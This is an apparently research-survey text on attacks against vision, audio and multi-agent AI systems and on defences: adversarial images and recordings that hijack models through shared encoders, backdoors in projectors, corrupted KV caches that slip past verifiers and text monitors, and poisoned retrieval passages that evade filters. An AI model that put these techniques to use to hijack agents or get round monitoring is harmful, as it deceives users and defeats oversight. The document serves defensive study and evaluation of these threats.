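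A wrong description also doesn't always lead to a harmful action. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed optimised patches in the screenshots of agents that operate computers and traced the effects from the model's output to the computer. Across 600 cases, the attack reached 84.5% on one of their measures but 20.3% end to end. Errors in the agent's later steps can protect the user by accident, though a more reliable agent might carry out the attacker's instruction more reliably.

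### One public encoder, many systems

In the attack by Zini and colleagues, the attacker needs the encoder's weights but doesn't need to run the language model. The reason is that everything after the encoder depends on the picture only through the encoder's output. If *M* is the language model and *q* the user's question, the answer to an altered picture *x*′ is

*M*(*P*(*E*(*x*′)), *q*)

If *E*(*x*′) equalled *E*(*x*ₜ) exactly, the system would respond to the altered picture as it would to the target picture, whatever projector and language model it used. In practice the two outputs are only close, which helps explain why success varies so much. But the same altered picture can be tried against every system built on that encoder.

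The necessary encoders are easy to get. Zhang, Xie and colleagues note that LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 each use one of two public encoders with its weights unchanged. The encoder is also a small part of a large model. Zini and colleagues report that it holds 18% of the parameters in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model but 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter version, which uses the same encoder. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture for the large model without the hardware to run it.

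A company can make this harder by retraining its encoder or keeping it private, but the protection is incomplete because encoders trained on similar data often react to the same changes. Pictures that Cao and colleagues prepared using a public encoder and projector also misled commercial models from Google and OpenAI.

### The same weakness in sound

Voice assistants have a similar path from an audio encoder to a language model. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a recording, such as a meeting the user wants transcribed, but not the user's request. They disguised their changes to the recording as natural room echo. Across 13 open models, the attack's average success rate was 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do, even with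 user requests that the attack had not been trained on.

Their tests on commercial voice services give direct evidence about shared encoders. The researchers prepared recordings on Voxtral Mini, an open model from Mistral, and tried the successful ones on the company's larger Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. For five of the six attack goals, between 37% and 65% of these recordings also worked on Voxtral Small, including 41% for tool misuse. For the sixth goal, making the model deliver an exact phishing link, 14% worked. These rates cover only recordings that had already succeeded on Voxtral Mini, so recordings not selected this way would succeed less often.

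Several detectors performed poorly. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to check their own responses against the user's request, the models caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. Another detector hid part of the audio and measured how much the model's predictions changed. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it missed between 21% and 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless recordings.

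### Does a narrower channel help?

Reducing the number of visual tokens might make a system safer if a wide channel makes attacks easier. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it. A compressed projector, such as the Q-Former in InstructBLIP, uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract 32 tokens from the encoder's output. An uncompressed projector, such as LLaVA's, converts each token separately, but a developer can then average neighbouring tokens to reduce their number.

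The researchers altered images to disturb either the encoder's or the projector's output as much as possible, with ε set to 8 brightness levels. They then scored the models' answers to 2,000 questions about the images.

| Model | Visual tokens | Score without attack | Encoder attacked | Projector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 77.31 | 69.30 | 71.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged | 144 | 76.03 | 68.63 | 69.19 |
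| LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged | 36 | 73.09 | 66.72 | 67.30 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 32 | 75.53 | 44.94 | 41.48 |
| InstructBLIP-XXL | 32 | 71.86 | 43.57 | 31.01 |

Attacking the projector did more damage than attacking the encoder for InstructBLIP, but slightly less for LLaVA, so LLaVA's projector added no new weakness. A second attack method gave the same pattern, and InstructBLIP-XXL's score fell to 11.52 when the researchers targeted the projector. Zhang, Xie and colleagues therefore advise against compressed projectors where security is important.

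The averaged versions of LLaVA are the best test of width, because the encoder and language model stay the same. With 36 tokens, the channel carries about 295 kilobytes, which is slightly less than the raw picture and one-sixteenth of the original amount. The attack on the encoder then lowered the score by 6.4 points instead of 8.0, and the second attack method lowered it by 11.1 points instead of 11.5. Narrowing the channel this much therefore gave little protection, and it reduced the score without an attack by 4.2 points.

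InstructBLIP's much larger losses can't be attributed to its projector alone, since it also uses a different encoder. The comparison between its own two columns is more reliable, and it shows that a narrow channel can be less secure than a wide one if its design is worse. All these attacks only made answers wrong, so the results may not apply to an attacker who wants a specific answer.

SpeechGPT may be an exception in the audio tests. It converts sound into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list of only 1,000, and the attack succeeded against it 15% to 42% of the time, depending on the goal, compared with an average of more than 90% against the other designs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the short list, which leaves the attacker fewer changes to try. But two of the models they hijacked easily also used fixed lists, with over 16,300 tokens. Those lists require about 14 bits per token,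 compared with 10 for SpeechGPT's, whereas each of LLaVA's visual tokens takes up 65,536 bits. If the short list explains the result, a channel must be extremely narrow for its width to protect against the attack. SpeechGPT is also only one model, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

### Testing an image without reading it

A monitor can check whether an embedding behaves normally even if it can't interpret the embedding. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses the fact that attacks made with carefully chosen pixel changes are often fragile. Slightly cropping or blurring an ordinary photograph barely changes its embedding, but doing the same to an attacked image can disrupt the attack.

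VALD makes ten altered copies of each image by cropping, blurring, compressing or hiding some of its pixels. If *T*ₖ(*x*) is the *k*th copy, it accepts the image when the average similarity

(1/10) Σₖ sim(*E*(*x*), *E*(*T*ₖ(*x*)))

is at least a threshold τ. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that about 95% of clean images pass. If an image fails, the vision model describes the original and all ten copies, and VALD compares the descriptions. If they disagree, a separate language model combines the details that most of them share into a new description. So VALD repairs the answer instead of rejecting the image.

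In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B with three published attacks, VALD detected between 91.2% and 99.9% of the attacked images and correctly passed between 93.0% and 96.0% of the clean ones. On LLaVA, one attack reduced the similarity between the model's captions and the correct ones from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD restored it to 0.716. Quality did not drop on clean images.

When only 5% of images were under attack, about 43% of VALD's alarms were false. False alarms matter less here than in a filter that blocks messages, because they mainly add delay. A clean image that passes the first test takes 1.9 seconds instead of 1.8, while one that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds. The right threshold also depends on the kind of picture. VALD raised more false alarms when the researchers moved from one collection of photographs to another without resetting the threshold,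 and receipts differ from both collections.

It is less certain that VALD would stop an attacker who had studied it. One of the three attacks was built to survive cropping, and a version of VALD that used only cropping gave no protection against it. The full mixture raised the caption score under that attack from 0.360 to 0.673. An attacker could try to survive the whole mixture, but none of the three published attacks was designed to do this. VALD is also poorly suited to defending against written instructions, since words printed clearly on a receipt are still there after a small crop.

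### Backdoors in the projector

The attacks so far involve components that no one has tampered with. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden response that someone has trained into a model, which behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger. The projector is an attractive place for an attacker to put one because it is small and all visual information passes through it on the way to the language model. A company that adapts a model using images from an untrusted source, or buys an adapted model, could acquire a backdoor without noticing.

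The trigger doesn't have to be visible. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) spreads a faint pattern across the whole image by changing the strength of some of its spatial frequencies. In captioning and question-answering tests on three vision-language models, the trigger produced the attacker's text between 79.6% and 99.8% of the time. A detector that looks for unusual internal representations did no better than chance on the two models with reported results.

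Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a way to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Their method, Perturb-Select-Restore, relies on their finding that a projector with a backdoor is unusually sensitive to small internal changes. It needs 256 clean examples and a copy of the projector from before the adaptation. It slightly strengthens or weakens each of the projector's output channels (the individual numbers it computes) to find where changes most harm performance on the clean examples. It then resets only those channels to their earlier values.

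They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with six kinds of backdoor, but not FreqDoor. Before the repair, every backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, and afterwards none worked more than 1.7%. Further training on clean data was much less reliable and barely weakened some backdoors.

The repair usually reduced performance only slightly. Caption scores, which started between about 118 and 128, fell by at most 4.7 points and sometimes rose. Accuracy on questions about images fell by no more than two percentage points in 11 of 12 tests. In the other, it dropped from 41.6% to 26.6% on a LLaVA model that the backdoor training had already damaged. Resetting every channel would remove the backdoor completely, but it would also discard what the model had learned during adaptation. In the Qwen3-VL caption tests, a full reset reduced the score to 68.8, compared with at least 123 when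 the method reset 30% of the channels.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method, including one who simulated the whole repair while training the backdoor. After the real repair, the most successful of these backdoors worked 2.9% of the time. This is stronger evidence than there is for VALD, although the same team designed both the attacks and the defence.

The repair requires a clean earlier copy of the projector. A company that adapted a public model itself can download the original again, but one that bought a finished model may have no such copy. If the backdoor was already in the original projector, resetting channels would restore it.

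## Agents that exchange hidden states instead of text

Two language models can communicate in text that a monitor can read, but some designers have them exchange their internal numbers instead. In an expense assistant built this way, the subagent that looks into the print shop would pass the orchestrator its KV cache instead of a written report, so a text filter would have nothing to check.

### What the receiver gets

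For every token a model processes, each layer stores a key and a value in the cache. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query *q*, compares it with all the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *K* and *V* are the stacked keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, present LatentMAS, in which the receiver puts the sender's keys and values in front of its own at every layer:

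*K* = [*K*_sender ; *K*_receiver],  *V* = [*V*_sender ; *V*_receiver]

The receiver then continues as if it had processed the sender's tokens itself, which works because both agents run the same model. When reasoning, an agent applies a small linear correction to its last layer's output and feeds the result back in as its next input, instead of choosing a token. It does this for up to 80 steps. Only the last agent writes text.

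Other designs connect different models. In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), both models process the same question, and a trained network converts the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, which sends only the last layer's hidden states. A small adapter turns them into input embeddings, much as a projector does for images.

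The designers argue that text is slow to write and loses information. Fu and colleagues timed one exchange at 1,596 milliseconds with text and 445 milliseconds with caches. In the text version, the sender spent 1,312 milliseconds writing. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was about four times as fast as text and on average 2.8% or 4.6% more accurate, depending on how they arranged the agents.

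These channels can carry far more data per token than text. Qwen3-4B, a small open model used in most of the security studies, stores 73,728 numbers for each token, or about 147 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Du and colleagues estimate that a token of text carries about 15 bits.

A LatentMAS cache also covers everything the sender has read, as well as its conclusions. The subagent's cache would contain the internal states for the print shop's page, including the planted line. Passing it to the planning model would undo the separation in designs such as Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which keep untrusted text away from the planner. A system could still label the cache as untrusted without reading it, but it could not easily extract one harmless field to release.

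### A plausible statement beside a corrupted cache

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested a compromise between exchanging text and exchanging hidden states. Several specialist agents hold different pieces of evidence, and each sends a short visible statement and a full KV cache to a coordinator, which writes the answer. A verifier reads the statements and can exclude a specialist, but it can't inspect the caches.

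The experiment used 65 problems from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which no single participant has all the evidence. With Qwen3-4B, the coordinator's answer exactly matched the correct one on 33.8% of problems with caches and 23.1% with the visible statements alone. The caches totaled about 279 megabytes per problem.

The difference is seven problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.015 to 0.231, so this test alone doesn't establish an advantage. Larger tests give better evidence of one. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, the same model scored 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text. But the text system sent only short statements, so the comparison doesn't show how well fuller written reports would have done.

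The researchers then corrupted one specialist's cache while leaving its visible statement plausible. The score, which was 0.323 without an attack in those runs, fell to zero. Switching on the verifier raised the score only to between 0.138 and 0.154. The verifier was unreliable even on the text it could read. When a compromised specialist argued for a wrong answer, the verifier rejected 33 of 65 dishonest statements and 89 of 188 honest ones.

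A filter that looked for abnormal statistics in the caches did much better against crude corruptions, catching them in all 65 problems without excluding any honest specialists. But it caught none of the attacks adapted to it, and the score fell to 0.077. A filter trained for the purpose also caught none of the attacks adapted to it, and did slightly worse than excluding specialists at random. The most damaging attack required full access to the coordinator's model, and versions prepared without that access did much less harm.

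*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that interfering with the caches passed between agents usually did more damage than interfering with the hidden states inside one agent. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) points out that when the agents run different models, a mapper has to convert the cache on the way, which gives an attacker another component to target.

### Training a reader for caches

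Caches may still be readable. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts an agent's hidden reasoning into text. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) trains a reader to compare a LatentMAS-style cache with the sender's visible statement, a comparison that Brito and Baquero's verifier couldn't make.

In a test on 2,000 groups of synthetic messages, the reader detected 93.1% of the caches in which a fact no longer matched the visible statement at a false alarm rate of about 5%, and 83.9% at a rate of about 1%. A simpler probe recovered the facts with 71.0% accuracy, compared with the reader's 99.5%, but detected 97.9% of the mismatches at the 5% false alarm rate. A monitor may therefore not need to decode a message fully to detect that it contradicts the visible statement.

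The messages contained known kinds of facts, and the statements followed three templates. A real subagent's cache could contain almost anything, and an attacker could try to design a cache that misleads the reader as well as the receiver. The result is still a good reason not to assume that hidden-state channels are impossible to monitor.

### Authenticating a cache

Brito and Baquero had more success with a check that doesn't interpret the cache at all. A message-authentication code is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. Their version works in four steps:

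1. The sender's software computes a digest of the cache with SHA-256, a function that reduces data of any length to 256 bits. Changing even one number in the cache produces a different digest.
2. The software puts the digest in a manifest, together with the specialist's identity, the session, the model, a hash of the visible statement, and the shape and type of the arrays.
3. It computes a tag, *t* = HMAC(*k*, manifest), where *k* is the secret key and HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a message. It sends the tag with the cache.
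4. The receiving software recomputes the digest from the cache that arrived, rebuilds the manifest and calculates its own tag. If the two tags differ, it rejects the cache.

Including the session prevents an attacker from reusing an old cache, and including the statement prevents them from pairing an honest cache with different words.

The check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. This is unsurprising, since the method relies on well-tested cryptography rather than a model's judgement. However, the test replayed earlier attacks using only recorded identities and metadata, because the records didn't include the full caches. In separate tests on actual arrays, the check rejected a cache after a change to a single value.

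A system also needs a policy for handling rejections. On HiddenBench, leaving out the rejected specialist gave a score of 0.338, while using its visible statement gave 0.185. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two policies scored about the same, at 0.450 and 0.460.

The tag shows that nobody altered the cache after the sender's software tagged it, but not that the cache was sound to begin with. A compromised specialist with access to the key can tag a malicious cache, and the coordinator will accept it. The damaging attacks described above came from compromised specialists, so authentication would not have stopped them.

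An attack can succeed even if the sender isn't compromised in the usual sense. If the expense assistant's subagent treats the planted line on the print shop's page as true, its software will correctly tag a cache that contains the false conclusion. Authentication doesn't prevent this because it protects the channel between the agents, and the attack came through the website.

### Limiting what a cache reveals

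An intact cache from an honest sender can still expose private data. If the subagent had read an employee's salary but never written it down, someone with access to its cache might still reconstruct the figure. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by transforming each cache before the agent shares it.

The transformation is trained against a decoder that learns to reconstruct as much of the sender's private inputs as possible. The transformation learns to make this reconstruction harder while keeping the information the receiver needs for its task. A constant, β, sets the balance between privacy and usefulness.

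With four Qwen3-4B agents on the privacy benchmark PrivacyLens, LCGuard reduced the attack success rate from 87.1% to 21.6%. Task accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 71.0%, and a helpfulness score fell from 0.780 to 0.710. Adding random noise instead let 33.2% of attacks succeed and reduced helpfulness to 0.285. Training agents not to reveal private data in their output left the attack success rate at 84.5%, because the data was still in the caches.

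About a fifth of the attacks still worked with LCGuard, so it would be unwise to give an agent a secret and rely on the transformation to remove it. LCGuard also doesn't check whether anyone has altered a cache. A system could add authentication to detect alterations, if the software computes the tag after the transformation.

### Watermarking a cache

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts the evidence of origin inside the cache itself. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 positions in every key and value vector. The sender adds a small amount α to some of the selected numbers and subtracts it from others, following a pattern of signs σ that also comes from the secret key:

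*Ṽ* = *V* + ασ

The receiver's software multiplies the selected numbers by the same signs and averages the results. Since each sign σ satisfies σ² = 1, the watermark always contributes +α, while the ordinary contents tend to cancel out. The software converts the average into a score and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01.

The watermark identifies the sender well. Across 1,500 handoffs, the score was at least 0.291 with the correct key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one, and the watermark had no clear effect on accuracy. When the key also depended on the user's question, only one of 500 caches reused from another question passed.

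Beheshti and Xu also describe the watermark as fragile, meaning that harmful changes should destroy it. Their own results don't support this.

| Cache | Score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked and unaltered | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compressed to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Moderate noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Targeted attack on keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Strong noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

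Every altered cache scored above 0.01, so the receiver would have accepted them all. The researchers count these attacks as detected, although their software detected the watermark rather than the tampering. A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the targeted attack scored higher than harmless compression. Scores for individual layers revealed which layers an attacker had altered, but the researchers compared them with the same caches before the attack, which a real receiver wouldn't have.

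KVMARK has a more convincing use in chains of agents, where each agent adds to the cache without changing the earlier part. The first agent's watermark should therefore still be there at the end. It was present in all 500 normal runs but in at most five of 500 when an agent in the middle discarded its input and made up its own. Authentication codes could presumably do the same if each agent tagged its own part of the cache. Neither method would catch an agent that keeps the earlier material and adds a false conclusion under its own key.

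### Does the receiver use the message?

These protections are only worth their cost if hidden states do something that text can't. Higher accuracy doesn't settle the question, because a cache might help the receiver for reasons unrelated to what the sender worked out. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. They measured

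τ = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with another question's cache

The two caches are equally well formed, so τ measures only the value of the particular message. The researchers first gave the sender made-up facts that the receiver needed and could not guess. They then used standard benchmarks that the receiver could attempt alone. The table gives the results for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B.

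| Task | Right cache | Another question's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up private facts | 100% | 11.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 75.2% | 74.8% |

When the receiver needed the sender's facts, the cache delivered them perfectly. A cache without the relevant facts gave 23% to 25% accuracy, about the same as guessing among four options. A cache from another question did worse than guessing because the receiver often used the wrong facts.

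On the standard benchmarks, the content of the message made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues ruled out an effect as large as 2.8 percentage points for all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested, a limit they took from LatentMAS's reported gain over text. The receiver still depended on a well-formed cache. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered scores by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered them by 0.4.

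Message content may matter more on harder problems. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied LatentMAS-style exchange on MATH-500, a set of more difficult mathematics problems. With Qwen3-4B, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, but 8.33 of those points remained when the receiver got a message from another problem, so slightly less than half of the gain came from the content.

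The channel's design matters too. On the made-up facts, Cheng and colleagues found that KVComm, which sends only some of the cache's layers, was 31% to 33% accurate, against 22% to 23% with mismatched caches. The released version of Cache-to-Cache did not detectably transfer the facts. Interlat did better in Du and colleagues' own test on simulated household tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded 70.5% of the time with the right message and 61.4% with one from another task, though they had trained the receiver to respond differently to the two.

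Cheng and colleagues did not compare caches with text as ways of communicating, but as a check on the task they put the made-up facts directly in the receiver's prompt. Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly, so short facts lose nothing when written down. Brito and Baquero's results suggest that caches may help more when an agent has to combine long or scattered evidence, although fuller written reports might reduce that advantage.

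Using readable text probably reduces the expense assistant's accuracy very little, since the subagent only needs to pass on a few details about the print shop. Text is slower than hidden states, though, which could matter more in a system whose agents exchange thousands of messages. A text channel also isn't fully transparent, because text can carry information that a reader doesn't see.

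## Retrieved documents: can false evidence be told from true?

A readable message can still mislead a system if it is false. Suppose someone with access to the expense assistant's policy collection adds a page saying that claims over €2,000 require a supplier check, when the real limit is €200. If the orchestrator relies on the new page, it will pay the €240 print-shop claim without checking the supplier.

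Researchers call this knowledge poisoning. It differs from prompt injection because a false claim doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a filter such as the Sanitizer may have nothing to remove. The false page is about the user's task and has the same form as the real rule.

### Two channels in one search

Looking up documents before answering is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it uses two channels. Before any question arrives, an encoder turns each passage in the collection into an embedding, typically one list of about a thousand numbers. When a question *Q* arrives, the system embeds it too and gives each passage *T*ᵢ a score:

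*S*(*Q*, *T*ᵢ) = sim(*f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*T*ᵢ))

Here *f*_Q and *f*_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The system then copies the text of the *k* highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, into the prompt of the generator, which is the language model that writes the answer.

The first channel carries embeddings and determines which passages the generator receives, and the second carries the text. The score measures how well a passage matches the question's topic, not whether it is true, so a page that gives the limit as €2,000 may score as high as one that gives it as €200.

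### The two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The retrieval condition requires the passage's embedding to be similar enough to the question's to put it among the *k* selected passages. The generation condition requires its text to lead the generator to the attacker's answer. A passage that is similar to the question but makes no claim meets only the retrieval condition.

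An attacker needs to add only a few passages. In a test on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia, adding five passages per target question to a collection of 2,681,468 made the generator give the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query either model, and had to choose the questions in advance. Choosing them would be easy for an employee who knows what the expense assistant looks up. An agent that searches its own stored memories is open to the same kind of attack.

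Even one poisoned passage can be enough to produce the attacker's answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the attack on 100 HotpotQA questions, with five poisoned passages for each. The attacker's answer appeared in 96 responses, and in each case at least one of the five passages would have produced it alone.

### Defences at selection

One defence is to try to keep poisoned passages out of the top *k*. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) offers two ways to do this, both of which assume that a poisoned document scores highly because of a small part of its text.

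RAGPart splits each document into *N* fragments and embeds each one separately. It then averages the embeddings within every possible combination of *k* fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often. Suppose a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, and RAGPart combines them in threes. Only three of the ten combinations contain both poisoned fragments, so if one alone is too diluted to affect an average, the attack influences three searches out of ten. If RAGPart instead joined the fragments' text before embedding it, one poisoned fragment might be enough to affect a combination, and nine of the ten contain at least one.

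RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides a few words at a time in each. If hiding some words sharply reduces a document's similarity to the question, RAGMask deletes those words and ranks the documents again. In tests with four retrievers and two collections, RAGPart kept out slightly more poisoned documents, while RAGMask did less harm to ordinary searches.

Both did better than a common filter that looks for unnatural text using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. On Natural Questions, unpoisoned documents had an average perplexity of 143. Two kinds of fluent poisoned document scored 119 and 74, so they looked more natural by this measure than the unpoisoned ones.

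Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a plain false statement that closely matches the question, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The whole sentence is relevant, so neither defence has a suspicious part to dilute or delete. The false page about the €2,000 limit contains this kind of statement.

### Removing groups that look alike

Once the system has selected its passages, it can compare them with one another. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, found that poisoned passages supporting the same false answer tend to have unusually similar embeddings. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters. It then gives each cluster *C* of three or more passages a suspicion score:

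*r* × log(|*C*| + 1) × 1 / (σ + ε)

Here *r* is the cluster's similarity to the question, |*C*| is its size, σ is the average distance of its members from its centre, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG deletes the cluster with the highest score. The table gives averages over six generators, with five PoisonedRAG passages per question. MS MARCO is a collection of web searches.

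| Questions | Poisoned passages removed | Clean passages removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100% | 3% | 4.0% | 87.5% |
| Natural Questions | 100% | 6% | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| MS MARCO | 95% | 10% | 8.0% | 85.5% |

Without a defence, the same attack succeeded 77% to 87% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 23% to 40% on GPT-4o. GuardRAG also needs no extra calls to the generator.

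GuardRAG can also delete honest passages, because they too can resemble one another. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the clean passages, and accuracy fell from 90% on the original collection to 72%. A company that explains the €200 rule in its handbook, staff guide and FAQ could lose all three explanations. One or two poisoned passages are too few to form a cluster that GuardRAG can delete.

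An attacker who knew about GuardRAG raised the attack success rate to 23% by making the poisoned passages less alike. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned passages built to escape filters. On Natural Questions, these succeeded 72.3% of the time against a filter that examines the generator's attention, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks.

### Measuring each passage's influence

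Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combine a defence at selection with one after it. They first train the retriever on pairs of true and falsified passages so that it ranks the false ones lower. The system then answers the question once with all five passages and once with each passage left out, and gives passage *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ) + λ max(0, Δ*H*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, Δ*H*ᵢ is how much the generator's uncertainty falls when the passage is absent, and λ is a constant. The system removes the passage with the highest score before it writes the final answer.

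On Natural Questions, with poison in 10% of the examples, the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time without a defence and 7.2% with the trained retriever. The second layer reduced the success rate to zero, with or without the trained retriever. The trained retriever mainly helped the system find the right document, which reached the top five for 31.4% of questions with both layers and 25.9% with the second layer alone.

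The zero comes from limited tests. Each test had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack, and Kumar and colleagues used their own falsified passages instead of PoisonedRAG's. The passages retrieved for each question included at most one poisoned passage. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect several poisoned passages that agree, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. The method also needs six answers from the generator instead of one.

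True passages can also be influential. If the company's real rule appears on only one page, removing that page may change the answer more than removing any other, so the filter may delete it.

### Letting the passages vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, RobustRAG, which doesn't try to identify the bad passages. It has the generator answer separately from each passage, or from small groups of passages, and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The generator can also abstain, and the system ignores abstentions when it combines the answers.

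Suppose the orchestrator asks when a supplier check is required and retrieves ten passages, two of them poisoned.

| Honest passages containing the rule | Votes for €200 | Votes for €2,000 | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 8 | 2 | 0 | €200 wins |
| Two | 2 | 2 | 6 | Tie |

When answers come from a fixed list, a simple condition shows whether a majority vote is safe. Let *w* be the number of honest passages that support the leading answer, *r* the number that support the runner-up, and *k*′ the number of poisoned passages. The attacker can't change the result if

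*w* − *r* > *k*′

In the first row, 8 − 0 is greater than 2, so the correct answer wins whatever the poisoned passages contain. In the second, 2 − 0 is not greater than 2, so the correct answer is not guaranteed to win.

Answers in ordinary sentences are harder to count, because different wordings, such as "€200" and "the limit is 200 euros", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and asks the generator for a final answer based only on keywords whose counts reach a threshold. In the tied case, "€200" and "€2,000" have the same count, so any threshold keeps both or drops both.

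The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. None of the filters can offer such a guarantee. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, the researchers proved that the answer would stay correct under attack. They mostly assumed one poisoned passage among ten.

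Xiang and colleagues point out that when useful honest passages don't outnumber malicious ones, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone. No method of combining answers can avoid this problem. When Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Llama-2-13B with five poisoned passages among ten, 62% to 76% of attacks succeeded. Many company rules appear in only one document, so two false pages would outnumber the one true page.

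GuardRAG treats several similar passages as a sign of a coordinated attack, while RobustRAG treats them as support for the answer. Which is correct depends on whether the passages have independent authors, and their text doesn't reliably show that. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses some outside information to prioritize more reliable documents, but the system then needs a trustworthy way to rank them by reliability.

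### Attacks prevented and mistakes introduced

A defence can stop some attacks and cause errors on other questions. To measure both, Dahal and Xiong recorded four answers to each question: with and without poison, and with and without the defence. Everything else stayed the same. They then calculated

*N* = *P* − *J*

where *P* is the share of poisoned questions on which the defence removed the attacker's answer, and *J* is the share on which the attacker's answer appeared only after the defence was switched on. A score that counts only prevented attacks reports *P* and leaves out *J*.

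TrustRAG filters suspicious passages, then resolves conflicts between the remaining ones and the generator's own knowledge. In a test of one version on 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses with the attacker's answer stayed at 60.

Those counts came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, as many studies do to measure success. Dahal and Xiong then read the 40 changed responses. They confirmed that the defence had prevented a wrong answer in 16 of the 20 cases counted as preventions, but had introduced one in only six of the 20 counted as introductions. The other 14 responses mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it.

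The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. The table gives the number of successful attacks on 100 poisoned questions from Natural Questions, counted first by text search and then by a language model that judged whether the response endorsed the false answer.

| Defence | Contained the false answer | Endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword voting, adapted from RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
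| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| A prompt advising caution | 70 | 55 |

Keyword voting did slightly better than TrustRAG when measured by text search, but much worse when measured by endorsement. Prompting the generator to be careful with unreliable evidence did worse than no defence on both measures.

The judge isn't fully reliable either. It agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 responses where it gave a definite verdict, but it gave no definite verdict on 26 others. The defences tested were adapted versions, so the table doesn't show which original is best. It is also unclear whether TrustRAG keeps its answers useful, because the judge couldn't determine whether most of TrustRAG's responses to clean questions were correct. TrustRAG has a further problem with company rules, because the generator has no internal knowledge of them to compare with the false page.

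The same issue affects GuardRAG's results, which also come from text searches. In one of its tests on Natural Questions, GPT-5 had 99% accuracy and a 13% attack success rate, so at least 12% of the responses contained both the true and the false answer. The scores don't show which one GPT-5 endorsed, so GuardRAG may have done better than its attack success rates suggest.

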